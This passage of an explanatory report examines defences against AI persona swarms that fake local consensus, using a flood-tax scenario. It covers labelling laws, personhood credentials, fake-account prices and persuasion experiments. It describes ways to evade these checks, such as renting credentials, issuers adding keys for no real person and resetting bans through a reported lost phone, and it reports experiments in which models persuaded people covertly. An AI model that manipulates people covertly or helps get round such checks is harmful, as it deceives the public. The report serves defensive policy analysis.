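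These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Reed Smith says an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the deadline for machine-readable marking to 2 December 2026. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), says this grace period covers only systems that were on the market before August. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives practical guidance on complying with the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, civil society, universities and governments. The code covers marks for text as well as images, sound and video, and offers an optional EU icon for visible labels. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for companies to show that they comply. Reed Smith reports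 that the code has since been formally judged adequate for this purpose.

China's rules are broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, since September 2025 all AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata. People can be penalised for removing a label or for labelling human work as AI-generated. The second penalty could matter in a dispute like the river town's, where somebody might put an AI label on the engineer's real photographs to discredit them.

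The United States has no general federal duty to label AI-generated content, and state rules differ. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and sound, and to offer users a visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start to August 2026 and will require large platforms to show provenance data from 2027. More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, many of which require a disclaimer. India's information technology rules, as amended in February 2026, require AI tools and platforms to label synthetic images, sound and video, and require large social networks to ask users to declare them.

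| Law | Would it cover a persona's written comments? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Probably, if they inform the public about a matter such as the tax |
| China's labelling rules | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | No, it covers images, video and sound |
| California's bot law of 2019 | Yes, if an automated account hides what it is in order to influence a vote |
| India's amended rules | No, they cover images, video and sound |

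California's older bot law comes closest to addressing swarms, because it concerns accounts rather than content. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to influence how they vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it would cover the bus driver but not the forty residents who post the landowner's messages under their own names.

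The European rules also have gaps that people like those residents could use. Each resident reads and approves the message, and might claim editorial responsibility for it. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that could cover a large share of social media users. It protects someone who uses a chatbot to write to the parents' page, but a paid resident could pretend to be doing the same.

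### What can a duty to label achieve against someone who ignores it?

Suppose the town's groups contain 1,000 posts about the tax. Residents wrote 700 unaided and drafted 200 with a chatbot, and the other 100 came from the contractor's personas. If every resident obeys a labelling law and the contractor doesn't, all 200 labelled posts come from real people. A reader who treats the label as a warning will distrust those residents and mistake the personas for people who write without help. As more residents comply, the label becomes a better sign that a post is not from the swarm.

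A platform can't solve this by treating unlabelled AI text as suspicious, because it would first have to recognise the text as AI-written, which labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

The labelling duty can still be useful after investigators have found a swarm by other means. A prosecutor would need to show that the contractor published AI-written text on a public matter and hid the fact. Without the duty, the prosecutor might have to show that the posts were false or harmed someone, which is much harder because many of them are only questions and opinions. The duty helps only if the law can reach the contractor, so a foreign state that runs its own swarm would have little to fear from it.

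Requiring providers to mark AI output could also make the work less convenient. A contractor using a commercial chatbot would risk leaving a watermark in thousands of posts, and would have to paraphrase them or switch to an open-weight model. Switching would be easy for short comments about a school budget. It might be harder for realistic video if the best tools are commercial ones that mark their output, although the contractor could still try to remove the marks or use real footage.

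## Can platforms check that an account belongs to a real person without learning who it is?

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to check accounts as well as posts, because the contractor can leave an AI label off a post but can't produce 300 extra people. In principle, a platform can confirm that a real person holds an account without learning the person's name, using a kind of cryptography that dates from the 1980s. But few people have a suitable proof yet, and those who do could lend it to someone running a swarm.

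### What does each check prove?

The *Science* article names six measures in a single paragraph and explains few of them. They prove quite different things.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Whoever logs in controls the device or password manager that holds the account's secret key | Whether that is a person, and how many other accounts the same person has |
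| Cryptographic attestation | An organisation signed a statement, for example that the key sits in a genuine phone | Whether the statement is true, and who uses the phone |
| Federated reputation | The account has a good record on other sites | Whether a persona earned that record |
| Verified-yet-anonymous posting | Someone checked that a person opened the account, and readers don't see the name | Who writes the posts now, and whether the checker kept the name |
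| Periodic reverification | The owner could still pass the check at a later date | Who used the account in between |
| Small fee | Somebody paid | Whether one buyer paid for all the accounts |

Passkeys are the easiest option to adopt, because phones and browsers already support them. The site stores a public key, and the phone uses the matching private key to sign a new challenge at each log-in, usually after the user provides a fingerprint or PIN. Because there is no password to steal, it would be harder for a swarm to hijack an account that other users already trust.

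Passkeys do little to stop a swarm from opening new accounts. One phone can hold passkeys for hundreds of accounts, and a program can imitate a phone unless the site requires an attestation from the manufacturer. That attestation usually identifies only the phone's model, to protect the owner's privacy, so a site can't use it to count phones.

Federated reputation could even help the contractor. The bus driver persona built its reputation by complaining about parking for three months, and a shared standard would let it use that reputation on the parents' page from its first day there.

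To limit how many personas one person can run, a platform has to tell whether accounts belong to different people. Marcus and colleagues imagine a digital stamp that proves its holder is a unique human being without revealing who they are.

### How does a personhood credential work?

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete design for such a check. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace where the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The design relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography, as was the case when the paper was written. The assumption about cryptography will need rechecking as AI improves.

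Suppose a clerk at the river town's council knows of a cheaper design for the flood barrier and wants to tell the residents' forum. She could lose her job if her name came out, but readers may take an anonymous account for one more persona. With a personhood credential, she would proceed as follows:

1. She takes her passport to an issuer, such as the state's licensing office. An official checks that the passport is genuine, that it is hers and that nobody has enrolled with it before.
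2. Her phone creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the office adds the public key to a list with one entry for each person it has enrolled.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some entry on the list, without showing which entry.
4. The phone also puts her private key and the forum's name through a one-way function and sends the forum the result, known as a nullifier. The same inputs always give the same number, so if she tries to open a second account, the forum recognises the number and refuses.
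5. When she joins the local newspaper's site, a different name goes into the function and an apparently unrelated number comes out. The two sites can't tell that one person owns both accounts.
6. When the credential expires, perhaps after a year, she renews it with her passport.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple version, the forum sends random challenges that a person with a valid key can always answer and an impostor can answer only half the time. An impostor would pass 20 challenges in a row about once in a million attempts. Modern versions compress the exchange into one message. The proof must also cover the nullifier, or the clerk could invent a new one for every account.

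A site can allow each person more than one account. If it allows three, the phone includes 1, 2 or 3 among the function's inputs, so each person can produce exactly three numbers for that site. The clerk could then keep her gardening account separate from the one she uses to complain about the council.

The credential's cryptography can't hide everything that might identify the clerk. The forum may still recognise her internet address or browser, and her colleagues may recognise her phrasing. If the issuer has enrolled only a dozen people in the town, proving that she is one of them also leaves few people she could be.

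### How could a swarm get round it?

The contractor can't forge a credential but could steal or rent real ones. Expiry dates limit the use of stolen credentials, because a thief can't renew them. They do much less to limit rental, because a willing owner can renew the credential and return it to the renter.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open any number of accounts. Bots already send CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. If each credential can open only one account per site, an operator needs a different person for each persona, and each of those people gives up the chance to have their own account there.

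Adler and colleagues recommend accepting several issuers so that no single institution can decide who takes part online. But this loosens the forum's limit on accounts per person. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, each person can open nine accounts, so the contractor would need 34 people for 300 personas.

Lost phones create another way to abuse the system. If the licensing office doesn't record which key belongs to whom, it can't cancel the clerk's key when she loses her phone, and a dishonest person could claim a loss to get a second credential. Keeping a record solves this, and the office still couldn't see where the clerk uses her key. But a new key produces new nullifiers, so a banned user could report a lost phone and rejoin the forum without being recognised.

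An issuer could also cheat. Suppose the office has enrolled 1.2 million of the state's 2 million adults, and a corrupt official adds 10,000 keys that belong to no real applicant. There would still be far fewer keys than adults, so an auditor who compared the totals would notice nothing. Platforms wouldn't notice either, because the proof that hides the clerk's key would also hide the false ones. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, but the auditor would have to match every key to a real enrolment. A platform that stopped trusting the office could reject its credentials, but that would shut out 1.2 million people.

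Verified people can also hand their accounts to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues accept that someone might do this with a dating profile, and suggest that sites look for signs such as activity at all hours. They also argue that a deceiver with one profile does less harm than one with hundreds. That is a good argument for dating fraud, but a swarm can still get hundreds of accounts if hundreds of verified people each hand one over.

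DL News reports that World, the project behind the World ID identity system, has released a tool that lets verified people delegate to AI agents. If a site accepts these agents, its operators can tell that each one acts for a real person, but not whether that person has read what it posts.

The forty residents who post the landowner's messages, in the manner of cyborg propaganda, would pass every one of these checks honestly.

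### Who would be left out?

The *Science* article calls proof that a user is human "no panacea". It warns that millions of people online lack identification, that biometrics put privacy at risk and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. It also warns that requiring real names may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers.

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. An issuer could instead scan fingerprints or irises, which nearly everyone has. But it would handle very sensitive data, its scanners might contain hidden flaws, and their accuracy may differ between groups. Another option is to let people who already hold credentials vouch for newcomers. Vouching is fairly good evidence that a person exists, but someone with several circles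 of friends might collect several credentials.

A credential that hides the holder's name is much safer for a dissident than a real-name rule. But a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics or block the equipment needed to issue them. People may also keep quiet because they don't believe the promise of anonymity, and few of them can check the cryptography.

People who don't verify their accounts may lose credibility as more people do. Suppose the forum has 1,000 real residents and 300 personas, none of which has a credential. If only 3 residents are verified, 23 per cent of the unverified accounts are personas, the same as in the forum as a whole, so a missing credential doesn't help readers spot a persona. If 900 residents are verified, personas make up 75 per cent of the unverified accounts. Readers would then have good reason to distrust all of these accounts, including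 those of the 100 real residents who have no passport or don't trust the licensing office.

### What do platforms use now?

Reddit announced checks that users are human in March 2026, the same month its rival Digg shut down after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Reddit asks for proof only when an account looks automated, for instance because it posts too quickly. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the company will rely on passkeys and Face ID for now, and may restrict accounts that fail.

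Reddit wants to confirm that a person is behind an account without learning who that person is. It prefers outside services that keep the check separate from the Reddit account, and Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* lists biometric and government-ID services among the options Reddit is considering. Users may still post AI-written text unless a community forbids it.

These checks should catch crude bots, but the bus driver persona posts only twice a day and might never look suspicious enough to face one. If it did, the contractor could answer with a passkey, which Reddit acknowledges does not prove individuality. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has suggested that some form of "proof of human" may become inevitable, according to Fortune (2026).

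World ID comes closer to a personhood credential. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, develops it. *Personhood credentials* has several authors who worked at OpenAI, though they say they endorse no particular system. To enrol, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which scans the iris so that the system can recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice.

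Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the system grew from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 to about 17.9 million in April 2026, with roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. No more than 3 in 1,000 North Americans have therefore signed up. If the river town were typical, about three of its 1,000 active users could prove they were human this way.

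Tinder, Zoom and Docusign have announced support for parts of World ID. A single impostor can do a lot of damage on these dating, meeting and contract services, but they are not forums where a swarm would imitate a crowd.

World's identity app, which became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, offers three kinds of proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Only Proof of Human, which requires an Orb, is meant to show that someone is a unique person. Proof of Presence needs a quick check by phone, and Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age from government documents. A platform that accepted Proof of Presence for convenience would lose the limit on accounts per person.

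*Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder* notes that governments have investigated World over possible breaches of data-protection law. World has rewarded people for scans with its own cryptocurrency, and DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game the scanning stations. This suggests that a broker seeking World IDs to rent for influence operations would look for willing owners among homeless people, though it doesn't prove that anyone rents out the IDs for this purpose.

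Governments are also building such systems. British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and Adler and colleagues also mention the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. A 2024 regulation requires member states to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, and very large platforms to accept it from users who choose to log in with it. People may use a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify themselves.

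The wallet could therefore let a platform rely on a government's check without seeing a name. But a pseudonym doesn't stop someone from opening several accounts unless the wallet also produces something like a nullifier. Using the wallet is also voluntary, so an operator could sign up a persona without it.

### What does a fake account cost today?

Most platforms ask new users only for a code texted to a working phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number, receive these codes in bulk and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of these vendors' daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index comes from Cambridge, and Sander van der Linden worked on both this paper and the *Science* article on swarms.

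University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

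When researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased codes, one large vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer had to pay for failed codes too, a working American account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one, based on the average American price.

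Registering an account with a Japanese or Australian phone number is expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. This protects residents less than one might expect from the prices, because a contractor can register an Instagram account with a British number and use it to talk to Australians, most of whom won't notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram the phone number is visible, so a foreign one looks odd and the operator has a reason to buy a local one.

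The election figures fit this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think demand from influence operations probably caused the increase, but the data cover only prices and stocks, so other buyers, such as scammers, may have contributed. The increase adds only 11 to 15 cents to the price of an average account, which is unlikely to deter anyone trying to win an election.

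In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The index could show whether British prices rise as a result, but buyers may switch to numbers from other countries.

Platforms remove some fake accounts after registration. In a 2024 test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies influence operations, bought fake engagement and found that most platforms struggled to remove the accounts behind it. X did comparatively well, removing half of the accounts the researchers had identified. A contractor who wants 300 accounts and expects to lose half can buy 600 at $0.25 each, for an extra $75.

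*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create accounts and automate campaigns. Long sign-up forms evidently no longer do much to prevent fake accounts, although these campaigns were not necessarily run by the fully autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues looked for in their October paper.

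Other firms sell complete personas. Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses AI to create accounts and their posts, and runs the accounts from a "phone farm" of real smartphones. It charges $1,500 to $7,500 a month and says it doesn't support political work, according to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025).

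In December 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hacker could take control of more than 1,000 phones belonging to Doublespeed, a company running at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. The accounts often promoted products without disclosing that the posts were ads. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes a later intrusion, in which someone tried to make the accounts insult the company's investor.

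The Doublespeed case shows that a business can afford real phones for its personas, and a real phone can create a genuine passkey. Doublespeed's customers are advertisers, so the case isn't evidence of a political swarm.

### Whom would a higher price deter?

Suppose a phone verification costs $0.25 and people would rent out a personhood credential for $5 a month. The rent is an assumption, since some owners might accept less and others would want far more if they also needed the credential for their bank.

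| | 10,000 personas | The contractor's 300 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | $2,500 once | $75 once |
| One rented credential per persona | $50,000 a month | $1,500 a month |
| One rented credential per three personas | about $16,700 a month | $500 a month |

Over a year, 10,000 personas would cost $600,000 instead of $2,500. Marcus and colleagues hope that such a system would make it "financially ruinous" to run ten thousand accounts in secret. It probably would be for sellers of cheap engagement. The Cambridge researchers cite an earlier finding that 200 fake comments cost about ten euros, or roughly 5 cents each. If an account wrote 100 comments a month, renting its credential would add 5 cents to each, doubling the price. For a firm like Doublespeed, credentials for 300 accounts would cost as much as its lowest-paying customer pays.

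The landowner might carry on. The personas spend three months settling in and six weeks campaigning, so the credentials would cost $6,750. If the flood tax would cost the landowner $200,000, the credentials are worth buying if the swarm raises the chance of defeating the tax by at least about 3.4 percentage points. With phone verification, an increase of 0.04 points would have been enough. The higher price would deter landowners with less at stake or less faith in the contractor.

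A state could easily afford to rent credentials in bulk. In 2018, American prosecutors alleged that the Russian project behind the Internet Research Agency's campaign had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million in September 2016. Renting 10,000 credentials would cost 4 per cent of that.

An operation may not need thousands of accounts. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that combined the faces of real influencers with AI-generated voices to inflame Canadians about the trade war with the United States. Its videos drew 22.1 million views between early August and mid-November 2026. At $5 a month each, credentials for all 293 accounts would have cost about $4,700 over that period, or 21 cents per thousand views. Few advertisers would consider that expensive, though a view doesn't mean the viewer was persuaded.

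Marcus and colleagues would require proof that a user is human only for "high-reach interactions", so most ordinary users wouldn't have to provide it. This rule might have covered the Canadian network, whose accounts averaged about 75,000 views each. It would probably miss the bus driver, who never reaches more than a few dozen anglers at a time. Synthetic consensus depends on how many accounts seem to agree, so a swarm can create it even if each account reaches few people.

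Fees are simpler than credentials, but even a small fee burdens honest users. Adler and colleagues object that payments fall hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the more profitable kinds of abuse. At $1 a month, the contractor would pay $300 for all the personas, and some residents would leave the forum.

Renting credentials may be easier than keeping the rentals secret. Every owner who rents one out knows that something odd is going on. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist or the platform, the chance that at least one of 300 owners talks is 26 per cent, and with 10,000 owners it is close to certain. A careful contractor would use brokers so that the owners couldn't say whom they were working for, but if one talked, the platform would still learn that somebody was renting credentials.

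Credentials would also make bans more effective. If moderators remove half of 10,000 personas in a month, the operator can replace them today for $1,250. With credentials, the forum would keep the nullifiers of the banned accounts, and the operator would have to find 5,000 new people each time this happened. In a town with 1,000 active users, a contractor who depended on local credentials would soon run out of people to recruit. This works only if moderators can find the personas in the first place, and if a credential's owner can't evade a ban by reporting a lost phone.

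## Could AI models be part of the defence?

Identity checks limit how many accounts a contractor can run, but not how persuasive the posts are. That depends partly on the language model that writes them, so Schroeder and colleagues want laboratories to submit their models to standardised persuasion tests. They also propose using labelled AI agents to answer swarms, and preparing both people and models to resist manipulation.

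### How do researchers test a model's power to persuade?

The usual method is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A test went roughly like this:

1. A participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to a treatment group or a control group.
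3. In the treatment group, a model argues for a set position for between two and ten exchanges. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages.
5. In one of the experiments, the researchers asked again a month later.

If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 49, the model's effect is 9 points. The control group is needed because some people change their answer when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them.

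Other teams have varied the design. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues had models campaign for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with each other and with campaign videos. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, including 56 elite debaters.

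| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over 2,300 | Support for a candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 19,145 | Support for an immigration policy rose by 20 percentage points after a chat and 13.5 after a campaign video |
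| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | Models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did |

About a third of the shift towards a candidate remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 per cent of the shift GPT-4o produced on British issues.

A standardised test would have to fix details, such as the instructions given to the models, that can change a model's rank. When Chen and colleagues told four models only to persuade, GPT-4.1 came second, with an effect of 17.1 percentage points. When they told the models to argue using information, GPT-4.1 came last, with 12.7 points, while the other three did slightly better than before. None of the models refused to argue its assigned side in any conversation.

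One test at launch wouldn't be enough, because updates can change how persuasive a model is. In the 2025 British experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but that these claims were less often true. When they told the March version to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. If a persona argued this way, fact-checkers could at least correct its false claims.

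A model that poses as a neighbour must also give up some of its advantage in length and speed. In the 2026 experiments, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice as much as ordinary people did. The bus driver persona would look odd if it sent an angler a long list of statistics, but it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

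### Does the effect survive in everyday use?

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

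Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take that person to the 64th.

Many users saw little of the hidden arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to create more openings. But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among users who received the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with few, yet their views changed no more. One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words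 on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments were open.

Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

A model's persuasion score in a survey is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will persuade people in the world. A swarm has one advantage over this chatbot, because its personas can join discussions residents are already having about the flood tax. But their comments are much more like passing remarks than ten-minute debates, and posting more of them may have little effect.

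### What changes when several personas agree?

A test with one model in one conversation also leaves out synthetic consensus. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which made the same arguments in each case. When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved towards the agents' by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one agent, they moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents had no greater effect than three.

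Only 3 per cent of participants said they felt pressure to agree with a single agent, compared with 12 per cent for three agents and 20 per cent for five. Participants did not find the arguments better supported when more agents made them. Song and colleagues suggest that people regard agreement between AI agents as repetition, since the agents may all run on the same system.

Residents who take the personas for neighbours would have no such reason to discount their agreement, so the experiment probably misses part of what a swarm could do. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives some support for this, citing research in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple visual tasks.

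The order in which personas agree may matter too. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that placed 127 people in group chats with three agents. On factual statements, people changed their opinions most when all three agents opposed them from the start. When two of the agents began as allies and switched sides one after the other, opinions moved less, but people's confidence kept rising until the end. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. A swarm might therefore persuade people more easily that the barrier will run over budget than that it isn't worth having.

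Agreement among the agents could also backfire. Some of Lee and Lee's participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and held their own view more firmly.

The share of personas in a group may matter as well. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents repeatedly described an abstract shape to each other until they settled on similar wording. Agents tended to adopt the humans' descriptions when they made up an eighth of the group, while humans adopted the agents' descriptions when agents made up three-quarters. When agents made up a third, the group agreed less than people did on their own. The contractor's personas, at 23 per cent of the town's accounts, would fall between an eighth and a third. But the agents in this game had no position to promote, and agreeing on how to describe a shape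 isn't much like deciding how to vote on a tax.

A persuasion test for swarms could keep the arguments identical, as Song and colleagues did, but present the speakers as local people. Researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. As in a test of swarm labels, they should ask participants to estimate local opinion as well as give their own views.

### Which developers have to test for manipulation?

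AI companies' safety policies treat persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety tests before release. It said it would instead rely on usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

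The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025, separate from the one on labelling, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe shortly after dropping that risk from its own framework.

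The code doesn't prescribe a particular persuasion experiment, so two companies could comply and still publish results that nobody can compare. A standardised test would solve this problem. Outsiders can run such comparisons without waiting for the companies, as Chen, Kalla and Le did.

### Could labelled agents answer a swarm?

The case for defensive agents rests largely on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still present two months later.

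Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that these conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

But models can also lead people away from the truth, as Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. A defender therefore can't count on the truth to make its agents more persuasive than the attacker's.

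The method also requires a false belief to correct, but the personas in the river town mostly express worries and preferences. An agent can't refute the bus driver's fondness for the river path. It could tell residents that investigators have traced forty of the comments to one paid contractor. That would correct the false impression of consensus, but none of the conspiracy experiments tested a message like this.

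Such an agent may still be useful if it is openly labelled as AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a bot moved people towards more accurate beliefs, although 51 per cent of the people in its group said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot. Some may only have guessed, since 22 per cent of the control group said the same. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that an AI label barely reduced the effect of a policy argument.

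Schroeder and colleagues would accept defensive agents only under strict conditions:

- The agents act only after someone has detected and verified manipulation.
- An independent body oversees them.
- The public can check the criteria for calling a campaign manipulative.
- Every message carries a clear watermark and names its source.
- The agents post a few precise messages instead of many.

The last condition matters because a defender can flood a discussion too. Suppose residents write 1,000 comments in a week and the personas write 500, so machines write a third of the discussion. If an agent replied once to each persona comment, machines would write half of it. Residents would have an even harder time finding each other, which is part of the harm the defence was meant to prevent.

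The first condition, that agents should intervene only where someone has verified manipulation, conflicts with the authors' suggestion that agents could prepare communities before a campaign takes hold, when there would be nothing to verify. One way to reconcile the two would be to limit early messages to general lessons about manipulation and allow agents to discuss a particular campaign only once investigators have confirmed it, though that confirmation might come too late.

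Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons not to counter malicious swarms with equal numbers of well-meaning ones. Platforms often reward outrage, fear and group loyalty, so a manipulator's posts tend to spread further than a careful reply. Defenders also can't use deception, impersonation or emotional exploitation without becoming manipulators themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments from the covert Reddit experiment, shows the kind of tactics this rules out. The experiment used invented identities and profiled users without their consent.

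If 300 friendly personas joined the river town's discussion in favour of the tax, residents might see a balanced debate, but they would know even less about what their neighbours think. The second false crowd wouldn't correct the first, because residents still wouldn't know how many real people are on each side.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most that those in power could use such agents for their own benefit, and the town council could easily do so. It proposed the flood tax and wants it to pass. If it also ran the defensive agents, it could declare its opponents' campaign to be manipulation and spend public money countering it. Labels would show residents who was speaking, but wouldn't stop the council from choosing its targets unfairly. A body with no stake in the vote would have to choose the targets instead. In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues also wanted a person to supervise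 the agents, which would help catch mistakes but wouldn't correct for an employer's bias.

### Can people learn to resist without distrusting everyone?

Prebunking lessons often show people a harmless example of a manipulation technique. In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed short videos of this kind as advertisements on YouTube. When tested within a day, viewers were on average about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people, in which text and video lessons could remain effective for a month. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned.

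A warning about AI can have a larger immediate effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. All 3,208 participants then talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the model would argue for added no clear benefit.

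Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI. But they measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long the protection lasts. They also didn't test whether the warning makes accurate AI messages less persuasive, including those a defensive agent would send. Everyone in the experiment knew they were talking to a machine, whereas a resident who has read the same warning may not think of it when an AI posing as a retired bus driver complains about the works.

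Many prebunking lessons teach people to spot features of a message, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, but the personas can avoid these features. A lesson about swarms would have to teach that a crowd may be fake, which could make residents suspicious of real crowds too.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and found that players caught more falsehoods only because they had become more suspicious of everything. For example, someone who rejected six of ten false posts and two of ten true ones before playing might reject eight and four afterwards. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported that fact-checks and media-literacy advice in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong also reduced belief in false claims but made people more sceptical of true ones.

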